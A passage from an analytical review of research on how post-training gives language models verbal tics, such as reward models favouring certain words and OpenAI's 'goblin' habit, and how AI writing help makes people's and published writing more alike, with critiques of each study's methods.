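In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), the same researchers changed their method. They first found words that Llama 3.2 3B used more after post-training. "Nuanced", for example, rose from 0.6 to 51 uses per million words. The tuned model then wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts without being told which words to use. For the test, the researchers chose 30 pairs of versions with similar lengths, where one version had many of the overused words and the other had few. They excluded any version with "delve" or another of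 the best-known AI words.

They recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa, and kept 4,039 ratings after removing careless ones. Raters preferred the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time. This rose to 54.5% for pairs without "nuanced" and fell to 46.6% for pairs with it, so raters may also have disliked that word.

Even a 52.4% preference for one version over another would matter. It corresponds to a score gap of about 0.1. If the two versions were equally likely before training, a β of 0.1 would set the target at 72% for the favoured version and 28% for the other. With β at 0.01, the favoured version would be almost certain.

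The evidence for the preference is weaker than the paper suggests. The main test gives a p-value below 0.01, but it treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though each person gave up to 20. A second analysis allows for differences between people and pairs, but it tests whether the preference rate differs from zero rather than from the 50% expected by chance. Using the same figures to compare 52.4% with 50% gives a p-value of about 0.13, so the result is suggestive at best. The model also wrote each version separately, so the versions differed in more than the chosen words.

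Existing preference data offer a larger sample. Zamaraeva and colleagues checked whether texts that contained certain constructions were more likely to be preferred. "Not only X but Y" and its variants raised the odds in all four of their datasets. "Rather than" raised them in three, most strongly in the two that people had rated, but made no difference in the fourth, which GPT-4 had judged.

This fits the idea that raters encouraged "rather than", but a better writer might both use the phrase more and win more often. Zamaraeva and colleagues therefore gave reward models pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they had the "rather than" clause. All four models scored the sentence with the clause higher. For sentences from 2019 papers, only two of the four scored it clearly higher than a control version, so part of the increase there may have come from the extra words and not the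 construction. Scores rose most for clauses that had annoyed at least one of the two human annotators.

A reward model can have preferences that didn't come from its raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examined ten leading reward models and found that the words they scored highest depended partly on the base model. Those built on Llama ranked words about agency and authority higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about communion, or connection with others, higher. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models also give higher or lower scores to the styles of particular language models. Style was associated with about 1% of the variation in the ranking of rewards on average, and with 4% to 16% for some models. Before attributing a habit to raters, a researcher should run the same sentence pairs through reward models built on different base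 models.

### Whether raters pass on their own English

A popular explanation for ChatGPT's use of "delve" is that the word is common in Nigerian English and that Nigerian raters taught it to the model. Juzek and Ward looked for their 21 words in collections of several varieties of English and found no variety in which the words were especially common. But most of the collections had only about a million words, which is very little text for counting a rare word.

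Chooi tried to test the idea with a natural experiment. Scale AI, a company that supplies raters to AI developers, closed its platform in Nigeria in March 2024. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so Nigerian raters might have worked on the earlier model but probably not on the later one. Chooi compared the bigrams in each model's text with those in collections of Nigerian and American English, scoring the distance from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

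| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from American English | American minus Nigerian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, tuned | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, tuned | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The last column rose by 0.0033 for Llama 2 and fell by 0.0016 for Llama 3.1. Post-training moved both models away from both kinds of English, so the rise means only that Llama 2 moved further from American English than from Nigerian English. Chooi reads the contrast between the models as a trace of Nigerian raters in Llama 2, but the differences are tiny, and there is no estimate of how much they would vary with different prompts or samples.

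Tuned Llama 2 also used fewer contractions, which fits the formal style that Nigerian schools teach. Tuning had the opposite effect on Llama 3.1, so post-training doesn't automatically make a model more formal. Meta could still have caused the difference by changing its SFT data between the two models. The Nigerian and American collections also cover different kinds of writing, and it isn't certain that Meta used Scale AI's Nigerian raters.

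The counts for "delve" are too small to show whether Nigerian raters caused models to use it more. Of about 400,000 bigrams in the Nigerian collection, five contain the word or one of its forms. That is only about three uses, since each use of a word normally appears in two bigrams. Post-training increased the number of such bigrams from one to seven in Llama 2 and from two to twelve in Llama 3.1. If anything, the similar rise in the later model is a reason to doubt that Nigerian raters were the cause.

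A stronger experiment would tune several copies of one SFT model on judgements of the same answers, using raters in a different country for each copy. Any difference in style between the copies would then come from the raters.

### OpenAI's goblins

Only a model's developer can check the rewards and data used to train it, and few developers have published what they found. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an unusually full account of how one tic developed.

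After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked that the search include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time, but use of both words rose further with GPT-5.4.

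OpenAI then found that the creatures were concentrated in responses to users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy", which told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as all other responses.

The habit had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that it came from training and not just from the instruction to be playful. It used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

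If creatures had not affected the reward, outputs with them would have scored higher in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't report the number of datasets or the size of the score differences, so it is hard to judge how large the effect was. Outputs with a goblin may also have been more playful in other ways. Removing only the creature from each output and scoring it again would show how much the creature itself affected the score.

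The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the model also mentioned goblins without them. During training, OpenAI tracked goblin mentions with and without the instructions and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. It concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

The habit also spread through reused outputs. Developers often use text that a model produced during reinforcement learning as SFT data. If outputs that mention goblins earn higher rewards, more of that text contains goblins, and the model learns to imitate it in the next round of SFT. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

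Comparing checkpoints could easily have misidentified the cause. If GPT-5.5 had picked up the habit of mentioning goblins during SFT, the comparison would have traced it to that stage, even though it began with a reward used to train an earlier model. Tracing a tic therefore requires knowing where the SFT data came from as well as what it contains. The same problem affects OLMo 3's lighthouse stories.

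OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, which is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy instructions. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that discouraged mentions of goblins.

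The audit provides strong evidence that a reward helped create the tic, but it did not include the most direct test, repeating the training without that reward. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, so if the tic became rarer in later models, that would not show which change was responsible. The reward was also for one deliberately playful personality, so the case doesn't show that ordinary raters like goblins.

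## How to test whether AI help makes people write alike

A model's habits can appear in people's prose when they write with its help. If many writers accept similar suggestions, their texts may become more alike even when they have different things to say. Experiments can test this directly, but published writing can't because nobody knows how the same people would have written without AI.

### The basic experiment

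Researchers give people the same topics and decide at random who gets AI help. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already write differently from those who don't. The researchers then compare every pair of texts on the same topic within each group:

effect of AI help = average similarity between writers with AI − average similarity between writers without AI

A positive result means that the help made people write more alike.

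Testing whether AI help makes people write alike requires comparing their texts with each other, because quality ratings don't measure similarity. Suppose four people describe a memorable holiday. Without AI, they describe four different places, and readers give the texts an average of 5 out of 10. With AI, the average rises to 7, but three of the four describe a sunset by the sea, so three of the six possible pairs of texts now match.

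The analysis should keep each writer in the group they were assigned to, even if they ignored the AI. Otherwise it again compares people who chose to use the AI with people who didn't.

Comparing pairs can also make a small experiment look large. Twenty-four writers form 276 pairs, but one eccentric writer affects 23 of them. A significance test that treats the pairs as independent will therefore give p-values that are too small. A permutation test avoids this problem by shuffling the writers between the groups many times and counting how often the difference between the shuffled groups is at least as large as the difference between the real ones.

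### Help from a base model and a tuned model

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, tested whether the effect depends on the kind of model. They hired 38 native English speakers with experience in writing or copy-editing. In each session, a writer produced three essays of about 300 words on different topics: one alone, one with OpenAI's base model davinci, and one with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback. The order of these three settings was random. Each writer completed up to three sessions. Together they wrote 300 essays on ten topics, with ten essays per topic in each setting. The topics included whether college athletes should be paid and whether schools should teach mindfulness.

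When a writer pressed the tab key, the software offered five short continuations. Writers had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay, but they could reject all of them. They asked about nine times on average and accepted one about 70% of the time with either model. The base model wrote 36% of the characters in the finished essays and the tuned model wrote 32%, so heavier use of the tuned model can't explain any extra sameness in the essays written with it.

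Padmakumar and He compared whole essays and also their main ideas, which GPT-3.5 summarised as about seven key points per essay. They measured similarity with Rouge-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, and BERTScore, which compares embeddings of the words.

| Measure | No AI | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of key points (Rouge-L) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
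| Similarity of whole essays (BERTScore) | 0.604 | 0.613 | 0.632 |
| Share of key points that were distinct | 94% | 93% | 88% |
| Share of five-word phrases that were distinct | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Essays written with the tuned model were significantly more alike than those written with the base model or without help. The base model's essays were not significantly more alike than the unassisted ones. Their similarity was between that of the other two groups on every row of the table, though, so the base model may have had a small effect that 100 essays were too few to detect. Still, the direct comparison between the two models is good evidence that the choice of model matters.

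The software had recorded every keystroke, so Padmakumar and He could check whether the similarity came from the writers' sentences or the model's. They matched each key point to the sentence that overlapped with it most, and credited the point to the model if the model had written more than half of that sentence. The tuned model's key points were more alike than the base model's. The writers' own key points were about equally alike with either model, and their use of common five-word phrases was much the same with or without AI. The essays therefore became more alike mainly because the tuned model contributed similar passages, and there was little sign that the writers imitated it. The five continuations the tuned model offered at a time were also more alike than the base model's, with an average similarity of 0.20 compared with 0.11.

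Some of the repetition came from the essay questions. The phrase "on animal welfare when humans", for example, appeared 12 times in the essays written with the tuned model, and it comes from the question those essays answered. The tuned model may have kept closer to the question. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because the paper doesn't establish that the two models shared the same base training, and supervised fine-tuning may have contributed to the difference.

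### Suggested ideas

People's writing can also converge when the AI supplies only a starting idea. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. One group had no AI, another could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing how the writers had worked.

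| Change compared with no AI | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, out of 100 | +0.87 | +0.72 |

"Usefulness" covered whether a story suited its audience and could become a publishable book. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained the most, while high scorers gained little.

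The stories became only slightly more alike. Similarity scores for the unassisted stories spanned 8.1 points, and the increases were 11% and 9% of that range. Access to more ideas barely reduced the effect, perhaps because they all came from the same model. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using AI but readers get a narrower range of stories.

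*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) reports a similar pattern for lists of ideas. According to the summary in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026), people who used ChatGPT each produced more ideas, but different people's ideas were more alike because ChatGPT had suggested similar ones to all of them.

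### Indian and American writers

AI help could also reduce the differences between groups of people. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each wrote in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o gave 65 of them, chosen at random, autocomplete suggestions of up to ten words.

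The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Texts within each country also became more alike, but by less. The significance test for the comparison between countries treats 6,960 pairs of texts as independent, although only 118 people wrote them, so the very small p-value overstates how certain the result is.

A classifier identified the writer's country for 90.6% of the unassisted texts and 83.5% of the assisted ones. On the emails alone, which contained few references to food or festivals, it was right for 82.9% of the unassisted ones and 60% of the assisted ones. Always guessing the more common country would have been right about 55% of the time for either set, so the assisted emails kept little trace of where their writers came from. The email results come from only 53 unassisted and 65 assisted emails.

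Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the AI pushed Indian writers towards American styles. They base this on comparing assisted texts from each country with unassisted texts from the other. AI help moved Indian writers 0.22 standard deviations closer to unassisted Americans, and Americans 0.12 closer to unassisted Indians. Some of that gap may be because Indian participants used more of the AI's text, which made up 53% of their writing and 42% of the Americans'.

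The suggestions leaned towards the West. The first food that GPT-4o suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Most people ignored these suggestions, and the share of Indians who wrote about Christmas rose only from 12.5% without AI to 13.9% with it. Their descriptions of their own festivals changed more clearly. For example, unassisted accounts of Diwali mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while assisted ones tended to describe sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

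AI also increased the variety of words within each Indian text, to about the American level, even though the writers had become more alike.

### One assistant or two

Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, tested whether a second assistant would preserve more variety. The 247 participants had five minutes to write an argumentative essay and five to write a creative one. One group worked alone, another had either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and a third had both. The assistants gave short comments as people wrote, and people could also ask them questions.

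The average similarity between different writers' ideas was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The increase over no AI was statistically significant with one assistant (p = 0.033) but not with two (p = 0.95). Both kinds of help raised essay quality.

The direct comparison between two assistants and one has a p-value of 0.065, which misses the usual threshold, so it doesn't establish that two are better. The experiment also changed the assistants' roles along with their number. The single assistant was a generalist, whereas each of the two had its own role, such as encouraging originality or improving structure. The roles, rather than the number of assistants, may have preserved the variety of ideas. Testing one assistant with a role and two without would separate the two effects. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative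 Ideation* (2025) also credits differences between assistants with reducing sameness.

The one-assistant group was divided between Claude and GPT, so the result may understate how alike people become when they all use the same model. People who had two assistants were more likely to feel overwhelmed or confused than those who had one.

### Where the person contributes

When AI does most of the writing, the variety of the result depends on which part a person does. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, divided the work on a story into six stages: planning, writing, reviewing, revising, and a second round of reviewing and revising. A different person or a fresh run of GPT-4 Turbo handled each stage. The final collection had 427 story versions, with contributions from 333 people.

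The average embedding distance between stories written for the same prompt, a measure of their diversity, was 0.53 when people did everything and 0.19 when the AI did. Readers rated the AI's stories as more creative, at 5.1 out of 7 compared with 4.35 for the people's stories. The next table shows the results when people took one role and the AI did the rest.

| Human role | Human contributions per story | Diversity of the final stories |
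|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1 | 0.358 |
| Writing the draft | 1 | 0.278 |
| Reviewing | 2 | 0.214 |
| Revising | 2 | 0.401 |

The paper's text gives two diversity scores for reviewing, 0.401 and 0.214, but its other results show that 0.401 is the score for revising.

Human reviewers added almost no variety because the AI revisers mostly ignored their advice. Human revisers added the most, but they contributed twice and no AI changed the text after them, so the comparison with planning isn't quite fair.

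Planning and writing are easier to compare, since each involved one person near the start. Their first drafts were about equally varied. After two rounds of AI revision, diversity had fallen by 0.04 in the stories with human plans and by 0.076 in those with human drafts. This suggests that a person's plan survives AI revision better than a person's draft. One possible reason is that AI revisers mainly paraphrased and elaborated on what they received, while human revisers more often removed or transformed parts of the story.

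Li, Hu and colleagues recommend human planning because it added variety while keeping creativity at the AI's level. Creativity scores didn't differ significantly among the four conditions, but with only about 24 stories in each, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

### What the prompt asks for

Inoshita and colleagues tested whether the wording of a request changes how alike the results are. They took 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the American electoral college, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each one in response to three different prompts. The first simply asked it to improve the essay. Another asked it to strengthen the argument, add counterarguments and make the paragraphs more coherent. The third told it to rewrite the essay in its own way. GPT-5 then scored several features of each essay from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated

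loss of variation = 1 − (variance of the scores after rewriting / variance before)

A negative result means that the scores became more varied.

| Feature | Improve the essay | Strengthen the argument | Rewrite freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 78% | 68% | 69% |
| Originality of structure | 36% | 29% | 52% |
| Depth of argument | 47% | −89% | 52% |
| Range of perspectives | −30% | −4% | −46% |

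Some of the lost variation was not worth keeping. Much of the variation had come from badly organised essays, which the rewriting fixed. After the simplest prompt, average cohesion rose from 2.1 to 4.1 in the weakest third of essays and from 3.5 to 4.1 in the strongest third.

The result for depth of argument is the main evidence that a better prompt can increase variety, but it is weak. A depth score doesn't measure which arguments an essay makes, so adding counterarguments to every essay could easily make the essays more alike while spreading out their scores. The students' original depth scores were also bunched closely around 2.1, so there was little variation to lose. Comparing the essays' key points, as Padmakumar and He did, would show whether the arguments had become more varied.

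No students took part in the rewriting, so the experiment shows what would happen if students accepted every change, which many probably would not.

### The Idiolect Erasure Rate

An idiolect is one person's characteristic way of using language. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, measure how much of it survives when AI rewrites a text. They train a program to recognise each author from other things that person has written. They then test it on new texts by the same authors, before and after rewriting:

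Idiolect Erasure Rate = accuracy on the original texts − accuracy on the rewritten texts

If the program identifies 80 of 100 original texts and 30 of the rewritten ones, the rate is 50 percentage points.

Malik and Awan had a small Qwen model rewrite blogs, work emails and news articles written before chatbots, for clarity and professionalism. They tested two author-recognition programs. One counts short runs of letters and words. The other, LUAR, uses embeddings trained to place texts by the same author close together.

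| Texts | Authors | Letter and word counts: before → after | LUAR: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 50 | 81% → 43% | 82% → 15% |
| Work emails | 20 | 94% → 65% | 71% → 19% |
| News articles | 25 | 91% → 81% | 71% → 70% |

LUAR's Idiolect Erasure Rate is 66.5 points for blogs but close to zero for news. The news rate is low because each journalist covered a particular subject, which LUAR could still detect after the style changed. Tests should therefore use texts whose subjects don't reveal their authors.

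The amount of rewriting matters too. A grammar-correction program lowered LUAR's score by only 15 points on the blogs. But when asked to preserve the author's voice, the model still removed most of what LUAR had used to recognise people. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash also had high rates on the blogs, at 58.5 and 60.5 points, so the effect isn't limited to a small model.

The Idiolect Erasure Rate can be high even if authors haven't become more alike. The recognition program is trained on original texts, so it could fail if rewriting moved every author's style in the same direction but left the differences between them intact. Malik and Awan report that the rewritten texts were also harder to tell apart, which is evidence of convergence. A better test would be to train a second program on rewritten texts. If it could identify the authors, their differences would have survived in a new form.

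### Editing an AI draft by hand

People who care about their style can edit what the AI gives them. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to do this. Each person chose six writing tasks in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or apology letters. They wrote a random selection of these without AI. For the others, they supplied the details, received a draft of about 150 words from OpenAI's o4-mini, and spent at least two minutes making it sound like themselves.

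The researchers compared the texts' styles with LUAR. Editing moved the drafts 0.55 standard deviations closer to the editor's own writing and 0.41 further from AI text. It also moved them closer to that editor's style than to other people's, so the editors weren't just making the text sound human. They replaced "assistance" with "help", adopted British spelling, or cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man".

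The edited texts were still closer to AI text than to their editors' unaided writing, by 1.43 standard deviations. Edited texts by different people were 0.69 standard deviations less alike than the original drafts, but 1.42 standard deviations more alike than unaided texts. If those two figures are roughly comparable, editing restored about a third of the variety the drafts lacked.

Most people didn't notice the shortfall. On average, they rated their edited texts as representing their style as well as those they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to edit an AI draft in future. They may have overlooked some of the AI's habits, or LUAR may respond to features that people don't consider part of their style.

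The gap between a person's edited and unaided writing is probably smaller than it looks. Each person did different tasks with and without AI, so LUAR might compare edited wedding vows with an unaided apology, and these would differ somewhat even if both were written without AI. Measuring how similar each person's unaided texts are to one another would show how close an edited text could be expected to come. The comparison between different writers is less affected, because the tasks they did with AI were assigned at random. The details were also invented and nobody would receive the texts, so people might edit their real wedding vows more carefully.

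### Replaced models and hidden AI use

By December 2026, newer models had replaced all the ones used in these experiments. The most recent models tested were GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the only comparison between a base model and a tuned one used models from the GPT-3 era. Newer assistants could have a larger or smaller effect. Patel and colleagues found that different companies' models were giving more similar answers, while Druck found that some well-known tics were fading. The Idiolect Erasure Rate is easy to recalculate for a new model without recruiting new writers.

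Experiments with people have become harder to run because people in the unaided group may secretly use AI, which would make the two groups' writing more similar and could hide a real effect. Li, Hu and colleagues blocked pasting, recorded typing and asked people whether they had used AI. They removed 40 of 467 story versions, including some from several people who had ignored the prompt and written about a dragon and a world without pain. The researchers suspected that these stories came from the same outside source.

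If researchers discard human stories because they resemble one another, the remaining ones will look more varied than people's writing really is. Exclusions can also undo random assignment if they remove different kinds of people from each group. Kumar and colleagues recruited 419 people for their writing experiment but could use essays from only 247, and they suspect that many of the others were automated accounts. Researchers can show how much their conclusion depends on exclusions by reporting the number in each group and the results with and without the excluded texts.

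## How to detect convergence in published writing and speech

Experiments can show that AI help makes people write alike, but not how much published writing has changed. To study that, researchers compare texts from before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Many of these comparisons show that the average style has changed, but fewer test whether texts have become more alike.

### Shift and convergence

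A shift is a change in the average text, while a convergence is a fall in the differences between texts. Suppose 1% of authors used "delve" in 2022 and 20% in 2024. If two authors are picked at random, the probability that only one of them uses the word is

probability of differing = 2 × share × (1 − share)

This rises from 2% to 32%, so the word's growing popularity has made authors less alike in their use of it. They would start to become more alike only once more than half of them used it. If all of them did, they would be about as alike as in 2022.

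To test for convergence, a researcher compares texts from the same period with one another and checks whether the average difference is smaller than in earlier periods. The diversity metrics described earlier can measure this difference if each period has the same number of texts, of similar length and on similar topics.

Both kinds of change can have three causes. A model may have written the text, a model may have edited a person's draft, or people may have picked up the model's habits in their own writing. Only habits that people have picked up would be likely to persist if they stopped using AI.

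### Excess words in biomedical papers

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, measured the shift in 15.1 million abstracts. They adapted a method from studies of excess deaths, which compare the deaths during a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. For each word, they took the share of abstracts containing it in 2021 and 2022, extended the trend to 2024, and calculated

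excess gap = observed share − projected share

*Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) reports that the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, while the trend from 2018 to 2022 projected 33%. If people's own use of the word followed that trend, the 17-point gap means that authors used AI on at least 17% of the abstracts. The true share is probably higher, because some AI-assisted abstracts don't contain the word and others would have contained it anyway.

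Counting a single word gives a low minimum estimate of AI use, so Kobak and colleagues also counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a list. A list of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave a gap of 13.4 percentage points, and a separate list of 291 rarer words gave 13.6. They concluded that authors had used AI on at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024.

Some words become more common every year, so the method also needs a comparison with ordinary years. From 2013 to 2019, no word had a gap above one percentage point. There were 190 excess words in 2021, but almost all of them were related to the Covid pandemic, such as "respiratory". In 2024 there were 454, of which 379 were style words.

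Holzwarth and colleagues raise the minimum by allowing for the AI-assisted texts that would have contained the word anyway:

minimum share of AI-assisted texts = (observed − projected) / (1 − projected)

For "these", this gives 0.17/0.67, or 25%. If authors used AI on 25 of every 100 abstracts, about 8 of those would have contained "these" anyway, so AI could have added the word to at most about 17.

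An estimated 89% of the biomedical papers published in December 2025 show signs of AI assistance, based on lists of words. This includes papers in which AI changed only a paragraph or two. For random 255-word passages, the estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

These estimates depend on the projection of how people would have written without AI. Holzwarth and colleagues tested their method on simulated papers and recovered the true share to within two percentage points, but people's own word use never changed in the simulation. If people had picked up "these" from AI text, raising their own use to 40%, the minimum share would be 17% instead of 25%.

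Neither study can separate AI use from this kind of borrowing, though both teams expect borrowing to be smaller and slower. Surveys suggest that direct use explains much of the change. In a mid-2025 survey that Holzwarth and colleagues cite, more than 70% of respondents used AI for help with writing. In another, from spring 2024, 28% of researchers had used AI to edit a paper and 8% had used it to write a first draft. AI editing is therefore the most likely explanation for most of these papers, unless researchers' habits have changed a lot since then.

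Holzwarth and colleagues also report convergence between two groups of authors. In 2022, 92% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained at least one of 251 marker words, compared with 79% of papers from other countries. By 2025 the figures were 96% and 95%.

Some narrowing is inevitable as both shares approach 100%. We can roughly correct for this by assuming that the words fall at random across papers, which makes the average number of uses per paper −ln(1 − share). This gives 2.5 and 1.6 uses in 2022, and 3.2 and 3.0 in 2025, so the groups do seem to have moved closer together. But authors within each group may still differ as much as before.

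### Variation in stories, news and abstracts

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) tested for convergence more directly. The paper, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, covers more than 880,000 texts. It combines a correlational study of published writing with an experiment in which models rewrote human texts.

The correlational part used about 318,000 stories from Reddit, 380,000 articles from the local news site Patch and 80,000 computer science abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of research papers. The texts date from January 2018 to November 2024, except for the Patch articles, which end a year earlier. For each month, the researchers calculated the variance of a writing complexity score. They also used a detector called Binoculars to estimate the share of texts written by AI.

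After ChatGPT's release, the trend in variance became more negative in all three collections. Variance among the abstracts had already been falling, and the decline became nearly three times as steep. Patch's variance also dropped suddenly at the release, but few of the site's writers are likely to have adopted ChatGPT immediately, so something else may have caused the drop.

Sourati and colleagues then used a Granger causality test to check whether adding the share of AI text in earlier months predicted variance better than past variance alone. It did for Reddit and the abstracts but not for Patch. Despite its name, the test can't establish a cause, since a third factor may affect both the share of AI text and the variance. The Reddit result is also fragile because the model used 20 months of past values for each series, so it had to estimate about 41 coefficients from about 62 months of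 data.

Falling variance could come from any of the three causes. Recalculating the variance without the texts that the Binoculars detector flags would help narrow them down. If it still fell, AI-written texts alone would be unlikely to explain the decline. Binoculars might have missed some, though, especially edited drafts, because it is best at finding texts that a model wrote almost entirely.

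A rewriting experiment by Sourati and colleagues provides causal evidence. They had three models polish 1,000 abstracts and 1,000 Reddit texts from before ChatGPT. The table shows how the variance of writing complexity changed under two of the instructions given to the models.

| Model | Instruction | Abstracts | Reddit texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | Rephrase | −21% | −16% |
| Gemini Pro | Syntax and grammar | −18% | −24% |
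| GPT-3.5 | Rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Syntax and grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3 70B | Rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3 70B | Syntax and grammar | +23% | −24% |

The paper summarises the significant reductions as 21% to 50%, which corresponds to a fall of 11% to 29% in the standard deviation. That summary omits the 18% fall, which was also significant, and the one increase. The increase was not significant in the paper's main test (p = 0.066), but its confidence interval contains only increases.

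The texts mostly kept their meaning, with an embedding similarity above 0.95 in 87% of cases across the wider study. Because the same texts were compared before and after rewriting, differences in topic or author can't explain the fall in variance. The experiment shows what editing can do if authors accept the whole result, but it can't show how often they do or whether editing caused the trends on Reddit, Patch or arXiv.

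The researchers also tested whether rewriting hides information about authors. They trained classifiers on original texts to predict traits such as age, personality and political affiliation. On rewritten texts, the classifiers' scores fell by about six percentage points on average but stayed above chance. The score for political affiliation, for example, fell from 0.66 to 0.59, while guessing would score 0.49.

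Like the Idiolect Erasure Rate, this test can't separate a shift in everyone's style from a loss of the differences between people. Style clearly shifted somewhat, since the classifiers labelled authors as older and as Democrats more often after rewriting. Some links between words and traits also weakened. Before rewriting, people who valued loyalty more used words about friends and words about family at different rates from other people, but afterwards only the link with family words remained statistically significant.

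### The web

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, measured the spread of AI text on the web for the Pew Research Center. They sampled 490,000 English-language pages from web archives dated January 2021 to July 2026 and ran them through Open Pangram, a free version of the Pangram detector. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 35%.

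The 35% figure may not hold for all new pages, because only 10% to 15% of pages have a machine-readable date. Pew Research Center reports that the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, most of them probably false positives. That error is too small to explain the rise to 10%.

Bestvater and colleagues also counted some well-known tics on pages dated after the release. The table gives uses per 10,000 words.

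| Period of the samples | Em dashes | AI vocabulary | "Not just X, it's Y" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 5.8 | 11.9 | 0.9 |
| Late 2023 | 4.2 | 21.4 | 1.9 |
| Early 2024 | 5.3 | 25.7 | 1.9 |
| Early 2025 | 6.3 | 24.8 | 2.5 |
| Early 2026 | 11.2 | 26.0 | 2.4 |

They report that use of the AI vocabulary, a list of 27 words and phrases such as "delve" and "landscape", more than doubled. Almost all of the increase came by early 2024. The early 2023 figures also come from what was probably a small number of pages, published within a few months of ChatGPT's release. From late 2023, use of the vocabulary rose by only 21%, while use of em dashes rose by 167%.

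The detector flags text that AI either wrote or substantially edited, so the study can't show which is more common. It also doesn't report how often the tics appear on pages that the detector labels human. A rise on those pages would suggest that people had adopted the tics, although some of the pages might be AI text that the detector missed.

These figures do not measure convergence, because Bestvater and colleagues did not compare pages with one another. Researchers at Stanford, Imperial College London and the Internet Archive did, according to Stat Significant's newsletter essay *How Has AI Reshaped Internet Culture?* (2026). They found that pages likely to be AI-written were more similar in meaning, and that the average similarity of web pages had risen along with the share of AI text. This is evidence of convergence in content, but it is correlational. For instance, companies may use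 AI mostly for marketing pages, which probably resembled one another before ChatGPT.

### Forty-four years of conference papers

A long record can show whether a trend began before people wrote with AI. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues analysed all 14,262 papers from 44 years of CHI, a conference on how people use computers. The papers for the 2024 conference, submitted in September 2023, were the first that authors could have written with ChatGPT.

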